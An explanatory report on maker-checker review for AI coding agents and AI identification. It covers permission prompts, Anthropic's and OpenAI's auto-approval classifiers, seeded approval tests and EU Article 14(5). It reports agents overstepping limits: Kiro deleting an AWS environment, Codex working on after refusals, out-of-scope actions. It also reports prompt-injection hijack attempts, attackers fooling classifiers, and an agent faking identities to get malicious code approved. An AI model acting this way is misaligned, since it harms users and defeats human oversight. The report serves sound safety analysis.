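One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The team loses 50 minutes, but a target like the software company's still rewards the author for one more merged pull request and doesn't record the reviewer's time. Measuring how long each author's changes take to review would show the loss, though it might also encourage reviewers to hurry.

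Many reviewers now try to shift some of this work back to the person submitting the change. Two thirds wanted automated tests to pass before they looked at an AI-written pull request, and 42% wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code. Vague, generic AI-written descriptions led 65% to postpone or skip a review. Some proposed limiting how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open, which is the most direct remedy when the maker can produce work faster than anyone can check it.

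They also asked for more explanation, especially when a change was presented as restructuring code without altering its behavior. If such a change passed its tests, 52% would probably accept it from a colleague without further explanation, compared with 20% if AI had written it. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

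When AI writes the code, review loses some of the teaching that made it worthwhile. Some respondents had stopped writing long educational comments on changes that looked like unedited AI output, because they doubted anyone would learn from them. As a substitute, one team added the lesson to its agent's written instructions whenever a comment led to a meaningful change in the code. This can improve the agent's next attempt, but it doesn't help a junior programmer understand the code.

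### Faster decisions when AI agents review

If human attention is scarce, an obvious response is to let AI review the code as well. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 public projects, from before any of the projects used generative AI reviewers until after agents had begun reviewing. Unlike earlier AI reviewers, which only commented on a change, agents can search the rest of the project and run tools.

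Reviews became faster in most of these projects. Where teams adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 days per 1,000 lines of code to 6.0. Where they moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 days to 5.9. Projects that had relied heavily on the earlier kind of AI reviewer saw no significant change. But dividing by the number of lines makes reviews of large changes look faster. A team that takes two days to review 2,000 lines appears twice as fast as one that takes two days to review 1,000. Agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes.

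Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, but they measured quality by warning signs in the review process and did not count bugs. These signs include a missing description, a very large change, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. The last sign accounted for most of the difference, appearing in 16% of pull requests that only humans reviewed and 53% of those that involved agents.

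A project that uses one AI reviewer for every change will show this sign almost automatically, so the result doesn't prove that more bugs got through. But it does point to a weakness, because an AI reviewer that tends to overlook a certain kind of error will do so in every change. Using the same model to write the code could make this worse, because the writer and the reviewer may then make the same mistake.

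When an agent opened the review or several agents took part, an agent usually posted a summary of the change, and a human then replied with one short comment. In one case the human wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. Such a check is primed, because the reviewer sees the agent's summary first. A good summary can direct a busy reviewer to the few lines that matter, but a reviewer who reads only the summary is much like the Citibank manager who read that the principal was going to the wash account.

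AI review without any human seems to work less well, though the evidence is indirect. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analyzed 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by humans. In a sample of closed AI-reviewed pull requests, most of the AI's comments were of little use. But maintainers may also have ignored changes they never wanted, leaving an AI as the only commenter. In that case, the changes would have lacked human review because they were already unlikely to be merged.

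### The person who prompted the agent

When a programmer asks an agent for a change and then decides whether to approve it, any misunderstanding in the request will also affect that decision. The programmer is therefore not a fully independent checker, even though the agent made the change.

Software that identifies people by account can easily let programmers approve code they told an AI agent to write. A ban on approving one's own work stops the programmer if the agent opens the pull request under the programmer's account. But if the agent has its own account, the ban stops only the agent, unless the software also records who gave the instructions. Without that record, a team could satisfy a rule requiring one approval without involving a second person.

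SLSA's highest level handles this better because it counts only humans as trusted persons. The programmer's approval alone isn't enough, whether the agent is the programmer's tool or an author. The exception is when the organization has exempted the agent as a trusted robot.

Reviewers can also become makers. Duma and colleagues found that 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failing test. The figure was under 2% for changes written by people in the repositories they compared. A reviewer who points out a fault and leaves the agent to solve it is still a checker, but one who dictates the solution has become a maker, like a bank's checker who changes an account number. Project statistics will count both as human participation.

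In Rahman's survey, 58% of respondents considered the expertise of the person who had prompted an AI-written change when deciding how far to trust it, while only 32% considered the reputation of the AI tool. Yet they were less inclined to ask the prompter to explain the code than they would be to ask a human author. They seemed to recognize that someone can accept responsibility for a change they prompted without being able to explain every line.

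This reduces the number of people who understand the code. In ordinary review, the author has thought through the change while writing it, so the reviewer is the second person to consider it. If the person who prompted the agent only skims the result, a colleague's careful review is the first human check. If the colleague also approves without reading, no human has checked the code, although the record shows a responsible human and an independent approval.

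### The Kiro outage at Amazon

An agent with access to a running system can cause damage without submitting any code for review. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that this had happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Engadget's summary of the report, cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption.

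An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the outage had interrupted a feature for managing costs. In a public reply, Amazon identified the feature as AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and said the problem affected one of its 39 geographic regions. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

The cause is disputed. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role misconfigured with wider access rights than it should have had. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting. The Decoder also reported that the AI tools had operator-level permissions. In Amazon's view, the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

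Both accounts can be true. The permissions made the deletion possible, and a careless engineer with the same role could have done equal damage. But the agent chose the action, and few engineers would delete a working environment to make a limited change. Broad permissions are more dangerous when given to an agent that may consider drastic solutions its user would have ruled out immediately. The default request for authorization evidently didn't prevent the deletion, and the public accounts don't make clear whether someone approved it or had switched the requests off.

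Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems customers are using. A second person can now ask why an engineer needs such wide rights, which would probably have helped here. But the review covers the access, and not necessarily what the agent does with it. A colleague might reasonably approve access for a small repair without imagining that the agent would make the repair by first deleting everything.

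Amazon's retail business reportedly went further. The press report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note in which the executive Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Senior engineers are more likely to recognize a dangerous change, but there are fewer of them, and such a rule would send them every AI-assisted edit by those engineers, trivial or risky. It would also exempt a senior engineer's own agent, which can delete an environment as quickly as a junior engineer's can.

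## Permission prompts for AI agents

The authorization requests Amazon describes for Kiro are permission prompts, which are common in coding agents. A prompt appears just before a command runs, so a refusal can prevent damage that a later code review would only find after it happened. But an agent may run hundreds of commands to produce one pull request, and every prompt interrupts someone who delegated the work to save time.

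### One prompt in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. The user describes a task, and Anthropic's model Claude carries it out by reading and editing files and running shell commands, which are typed instructions that can, for example, start a program or delete a folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, every file edit and shell command originally needed the user's approval by default.

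In an example from Anthropic's manual, Claude proposes running a project's automated tests. The prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", above the command itself, `npm test`. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to automatic approval, or refuse. A user who refuses can add a comment, which Claude receives as the reason before continuing with the task. Without a comment, Claude normally stops.

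The prompt shows the command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports of file damage by agents, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Citibank's approvers had the same difficulty with the Revlon payment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only a one-line command, which gives the reviewer less information than the diffs used for file edits.

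A refusal may also stop less than the user intended. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, a coding agent made by OpenAI. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean that the agent should not use the password at all, but the prompt records only an objection to one command.

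### How a click becomes a standing permission

In Anthropic's Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" creates a standing permission, which is permanent within the same project for a shell command but lasts only until the session ends for file edits. Users can also write rules that allow a class of commands, forbid it or always require a prompt. The Claude Code software enforces these rules, so they still apply if the model misinterprets or loses track of an instruction.

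Permission rules match only a command's wording. A rule that allows everything beginning with `git`, rather than just `git log`, lets Claude delete work as well as read a project's history. A ban on commands beginning with `git push` does not stop a push if an option comes between the two words. A rule that allows everything beginning with `python` permits almost anything, because Claude can write a program and run it with Python.

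Many users had set permissions this broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had nearly as broad rules for Python or similar programs. These two figures could be shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or shares of the rule-writers, in which case about 24% of all users had a very broad rule. Also, 62% had either turned off prompts at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off.

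OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. A sizable minority allowed Codex to run any command that began with `python`, and one configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself without permission prompts. Of the 290 damage reports, 80 involved users who had approved everything in advance.

Not all these permissions were considered choices. A third of the practitioners who answered Salerno's questions about prompts said they had become less careful over time, and some interviewees approved requests because they were rushing to meet a deadline. Software that learned from such approvals what to allow in future would keep allowing actions that people had approved without much thought.

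### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In plan mode, Claude studies the project and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the user accepts it. The company takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely than commands.

Rejecting a plan isn't necessarily a judgment about safety. Anthropic's *permission modes*, in its manual, gives the label of the rejection button as "No, keep planning", and the user then tells Claude what to change. Someone who wants a smaller first step, or who has just remembered a requirement, will press the same button as someone who notices a dangerous deletion. Rejection is a normal part of drafting a plan, whereas a command that runs tests seldom needs much revision. Anthropic could distinguish safety objections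 from ordinary revisions by counting how many of the users' replies mention a risk, or by planting a dangerous step in some plans.

The 97% approval rate also doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one command in 100 is objectionable, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, yet it stops most of the dangerous actions in OpenAI's tests.

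Plans suit human reviewers better in one respect, because the user makes one decision about purpose, which they understand best, instead of dozens about the wording of commands. An engineer who read "delete and recreate the environment" in a plan for a small repair might well have objected. But a plan to "remove old branches" can sound reasonable and still lead to a command that deletes a colleague's work.

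### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic published a seeded test of permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

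The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
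| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is 800 more than a person alone would have stopped. Compared with the classifier alone, adding a person would have stopped one more dangerous command in about 175 sessions, and that person would have had to answer every prompt in those sessions.

The formula for independent checkers predicts a combined detection rate of 90.5%, with people catching about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught only six. People blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognize. People caught so few commands overall, though, that even complete independence would have added only 1.5 percentage points to the classifier's detection rate.

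People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but it may also be that testers who clicked through prompts fastest were more likely to reach 50. Because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, a break every 50 prompts would not prevent most of these approvals.

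The testers were not working in their own code, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something, and they were less likely to know which folders mattered. The code's owners might examine prompts more closely, but they might also have approved the same kind of command hundreds of times. Being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, unless they thought the researchers cared only about finishing the coding task.

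A single planted command also tests for only a few of the possible harms. These commands were recognizably dangerous from their text alone, which suits a classifier trained to recognize such text. Some of the worst mistakes involve ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, and the user may be the only one who knows the target is wrong.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is hard to interpret without the share of harmless commands blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives that figure for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. The same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

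Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The programmer Simon Willison accepted its case against constant prompts. But in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files (Willison, 2026). The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the gap is so wide that the classifier would probably still be better at spotting obviously dangerous commands among routine ones.

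### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of seven out of ten meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at least this serious that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions.

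These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm, and the system flags all six. If it also flags 89 harmless sessions in manual mode and 244 in auto mode, the rates are 6 out of 95 (6.3%) for manual and 6 out of 250 (2.4%) for auto. The published gap would then appear even though the two modes were equally safe.

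Users also choose the mode to fit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious damage. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

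### A classifier for routine actions

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default, starting with new sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder without review. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier that a risky action is fine, and the contents because they may include instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier's check is therefore less influenced in advance than the user's, since a permission prompt includes a description of the command. But the classifier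 also lacks useful information, so if Claude proposes to delete a job by its number, it may not know where the number came from.

The review has a quick first stage that errs toward blocking and a second stage that reasons more carefully about whatever the first flags. An action goes ahead if either stage allows it, which makes this a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's terms, with the drawback that more bad actions get through. In tests of the earlier version, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize Claude to overwrite the code's shared history.

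When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Ordinary permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user can also lift many blocks by giving written permission in the conversation, but must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic, permission to force-push, which means overwriting shared history, must also name the branch. Writing such specific permission takes more thought than pressing yes, so it is probably better evidence of consent.

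OpenAI introduced a comparable system, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can change only certain files and can't use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page, explains that these limits stay the same and only the reviewer of requests to go beyond them changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect on OpenAI's own staff with 10,000 actions:

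- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval.
- 720 go to a separate reviewing agent, which approves 713 and denies seven.
- After four of the seven denials Codex finds a safer alternative, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

A person faced three prompts instead of 720. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee, because people and AI systems trying to mislead it sometimes succeeded. It also does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

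Sending only the exceptions to people can recreate the hospital alert problem. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It will block about 40 harmless actions for each dangerous one. If users had to judge all of these, they would soon learn that a blocked action is usually fine. Letting the agent try another route first spares users most of these decisions, but they may not hear about the dangerous attempt.

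### What users know and classifiers don't

Automated approval looked much worse in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Many requests were vague about which items the agent could touch. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the agent was meant to delete only the user's own.

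| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved by its checker | Permitted actions blocked by its checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers had little chance of doing well, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions to the checkers again, the share wrongly approved fell to between 8% and 26%. Stating the limits at the start worked better than checking for violations later. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

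Users know these unstated limits, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether users would notice a violation in a prompt. Other experiments suggest that people can review much better than Anthropic's testers did.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. They may have allowed some of the others deliberately, since a traveler might want the lounge pass.

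Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of all overreaching actions. Yan can't say why they approved more, but writing the rules may have made them feel they had already taken precautions.

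The design of the prompt matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has said an auditor may see only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from raw invoices. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so a conventional prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

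| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the drop from 55% to 24% is large. Even with the short description, people stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

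The most important difference is probably how often the proposed action was bad. Half of Hossain's requests and seven of Yan's 18 actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also judged plain descriptions of everyday actions instead of shell commands. These conditions are easier than real work with a coding agent, so 60% isn't a realistic expectation there. But the results are evidence against treating 13.6% as the limit of human ability.

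### One company as maker and checker

In auto mode, Anthropic supplies both the model that proposes an action and the model that approves it. Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating these two roles in a similar arrangement at OpenAI. The main agent tries to finish the task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only decides whether the action should run.

However, the two models may share blind spots, as in AI code review. In Yang's test, Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. A mistake in the company's approval policy would affect all its customers at once. An attacker who finds a command that gets past a classifier may be able to use it against thousands of people, whereas human reviewers, even careless ones, differ from one another.

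A maker and checker can share an employer, as they usually do at a bank. If both fail, the bank loses its own money or money it owes its customers. But when Claude deletes a customer's database, the customer bears most of the loss, so Fama and Jensen's argument for separation applies. Anthropic also gains from fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. A serious accident would damage Anthropic's reputation, so its interests partly overlap with the customer's.

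Outside tests help only if they measure the checker. Anthropic commissioned one from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to hijack each of several models with hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission prompts and the classifier both turned off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack, the test provides little evidence about what the classifier added. In a separate exercise, Anthropic improved the classifier using attacks supplied by the safety company Apollo Research, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

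Using another company's model as the checker would reduce the shared interests and probably some of the shared misses. Tony Garcia, security chief of the financial technology company Infineo, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that his team has a different model look for security flaws without telling it that an agent wrote the code. This wouldn't solve the problem of vague requests, though. When Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions, even the setup that best separated permitted from forbidden actions missed 29% of the forbidden ones.

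Auto mode therefore separates proposing from approving, but both tasks still serve the same interests. This makes it a weak substitute for an independent party, though it is useful protection against an agent's mistakes. Customers can restore some independence by writing their own rules, which no model can override, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

### Keeping people for high-risk actions

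Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its engineers wrote of the earlier version that replacing someone who carefully checks every action would arguably be a step backwards. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured typical approval of routine prompts rather than careful review of a few important ones. But turning off auto mode for a risky job helps only if the user then reviews carefully, because auto mode is a better checker than someone who clicks yes out of habit.

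AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies building agents, recommends stricter approval for riskier actions. Agents may read information without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If nobody responds in time, the system should usually block the action. AWS also recommends that companies use fixed rules, not an AI model alone, to rate the risk of each action, because hostile text could cause a model to rate a dangerous action as safe.

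AWS would allow standing permissions only for a specific command or resource, with a record of each and a way to revoke it. High-risk actions would need new approval, at least periodically. This would rule out the broad Python permissions that many Claude Code users had written.

Whether an action can be undone is a sensible test for deciding its level, and Garcia uses it. The test would put a message to a customer above an edit to a file that the team can restore. Two of the engineers in Vorwerck's account make a similar distinction. One, at the robotics company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks reviews before they go to colleagues. The other, at Garner Health, has barred automatic approval of emails and Slack messages.

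Showing people fewer prompts also leaves them time to read more detailed ones. Hossain's most detailed prompt took 33 seconds, so 200 approvals a day at that rate would take nearly two hours, while five would take less than three minutes. But cutting the number may not be enough to make people more careful. In Yan's study, a third group saw only ten of the 18 actions because a model had approved the rest, and they blocked 53.9% of the overreaching ones, no more than people who saw all 18.

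A system that reserves approval for people must also verify that the approver is a person. TechTarget describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities and tried to get a human to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, but an agent that can create accounts could also try to approve its own work, like a bank employee who creates a login for a fictitious checker. Garcia suggests requiring a fingerprint or a physical security key for important approvals. Either would make it harder for an agent to impersonate the checker.

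## The EU rule that two people must confirm an AI identification

Most organizations decide for themselves how many people must approve what an AI system proposes, but EU law sets a minimum for one kind of proposal. When software identifies somebody from a distance, for example by comparing a face in security footage with a database, at least two people must confirm the match before the organization acts on it. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains this rule, which does not apply until December 2027.

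### What Article 14(5) requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system, disregard its output and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Paragraph 5 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page adds a rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, may take "no action or decision" based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

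The software is therefore the maker, and both people are checkers. The EU rule is stricter than NIST's dual-authorization control, which two people can satisfy by clicking a button. Article 14(5) requires each checker to verify the match, know how to do so, and have the authority to reject it.

The company that supplies the system, called the provider, shares the responsibility and must either build the oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider can make software that withholds a match until two accounts have confirmed it, but the deployer must still find and assign two competent people.

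### Which identifications are covered

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) define remote biometric identification by three conditions. The system's purpose must be to establish who someone is, it must work without that person's active involvement, and it must compare their biometric data with a reference database. A search for a burglary suspect using an image from a private security camera meets all three. So does software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive, where a mistake would usually matter much less.

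The rule doesn't cover unlocking a phone with a face or comparing a traveler with their passport photo at an airport gate. It also doesn't cover tracking a suspect by a red scarf or a number plate, because neither is biometric data.

Because of the condition about active involvement, the rule can cover one use of face recognition at a stadium but not another. Two people must confirm each match if the stadium uses footage from its ceiling cameras to identify offenders after a fight. The rule doesn't apply to face recognition used at the entrance to turn away banned fans, because each fan steps in front of the camera. A fan wrongly refused entry can show some identification on the spot, though this helps only if the steward is willing to doubt the match. Someone wrongly identified from footage may not know about it until the police arrive.

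A provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a person will review the results. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose.

### The exemption for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 doesn't define "disproportionate", and these are the fields in which a wrong match is most likely to lead to someone losing their liberty.

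The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 required two people to verify and confirm each identification. It did not include the word "separately" or an exception for the police. Governments then negotiated their own version in the Council of the EU. The French presidency redrafted Articles 8 to 85, which include Article 14, and presented a full compromise text in June 2022, according to the Council of the EU. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported that a later compromise, from the Czech presidency that October, extended the exemption from the four-eyes principle. The article doesn't give the governments' reasons or the scope of the exemption in an earlier draft.

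Some exemption is defensible. Police looking for a kidnapped child may have only minutes, and a small border post may have only one trained examiner on duty at night. NIST's guidance on dual authorization makes a similar allowance for emergencies. But this supports exempting urgent cases, not whole fields of government. Detectives investigating a months-old theft have time to find a second examiner.

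Police who use the exemption still face other limits. When they run a targeted search of recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26(10) generally requires them to request authorization, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. The judge or authority decides whether the search is allowed, not whether the resulting match is correct. The article also forbids police to take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of such a search. This seems to require other evidence, but not a second examiner.

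### Who the two people can be

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* reproduces the passage that explains the rule. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles. This one allows the two people to come from one organization or several, and one of them can be the person operating the system.

An operator who chose the image, ran the search and picked a candidate from the results has already helped to make the identification. If that person also counts as one of the two checkers, only one checker is new to the match. A bank would not let a clerk who entered a payment count as one of its approvers. A stricter deployer could have two people other than the operator verify the result, but the recital doesn't require this.

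The recital also states that the requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and that it "could be sufficient" for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. One reading is that a log entry is enough proof of verification, so nobody has to write a report about each match. A more permissive reading is that two recorded clicks are enough to comply. The first fits the article better, because someone who clicks without looking has confirmed the match but not verified it. The log could also record how long each person looked, what they saw and how often they reject a match, to help an inspector judge whether they verified it.

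### Separate checks may still be primed

"Separately" could mean that each person makes their own decision, or that neither person knows the other's verdict. The second meaning gives more protection, because a reviewer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed a match has less reason to look closely. Under either meaning, both people could still see the software's answer first.

The AI's output can therefore influence both checks. If the screen shows two photographs under the words "match, 97%", two reviewers aren't independent of the machine even if they work in different rooms. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require independence, and hospitals found it hard to achieve even when their policy required it.

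A provider could get much closer to an independent check by designing the screen to hide the score and mix the proposed match with pairs of photographs known to show different people. Reviewers would then judge each pair without knowing which one the software had selected. The known pairs would also serve as a seeded test, because anyone who often accepted them would be a poor checker. This design would satisfy Article 14(5), but it would take longer, and some deployers might call the delay unnecessary.

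### When the duty begins

The two-person rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, postponed it to December 2, 2027, along with the other requirements for this category of high-risk system. The Act's consolidated text shows no changes to Article 14.

The amending law attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one of the expected standards, on quality management, appeared that month and that the rest were still in development.

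If a system is already in use before December 2027, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. A private company could therefore keep using an existing system unchanged without ever coming under the two-person rule, which gives it a reason not to upgrade.

There is also no official advice on how to carry out the check. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, cover which systems are high-risk and leave human oversight to another set, which the Commission was preparing in 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), covering general principles, state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The oversight guidelines would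 be the natural place to explain whether "separately" means that reviewers must not see each other's verdicts or the software's score.

### How well people judge the software's candidates

People recognize friends and relatives easily, even in bad photographs, but are much worse at comparing photographs of strangers. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people make such comparisons when using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database of passport photographs and listed the faces most similar to the applicant's. Participants then decided whether the applicant was among them.

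Students made errors on more than 50% of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Software has improved greatly since 2015, so these figures don't describe the accuracy of a modern system. But the comparison between the groups still suggests that years of using the software don't by themselves provide the competence that Article 14(5) requires.

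The task is hard partly because the software searches for the most similar faces, so when the right person isn't in the database, the top candidates are lookalikes. A larger database is likely to contain a closer lookalike.

A second person does help when both people judge the photographs for themselves. In *Unfamiliar face matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) asked people to decide, alone or with a partner, whether two photographs showed the same person. Pairs were more accurate than individuals. The weaker member of a pair also improved, and kept some of that improvement when working alone afterwards.

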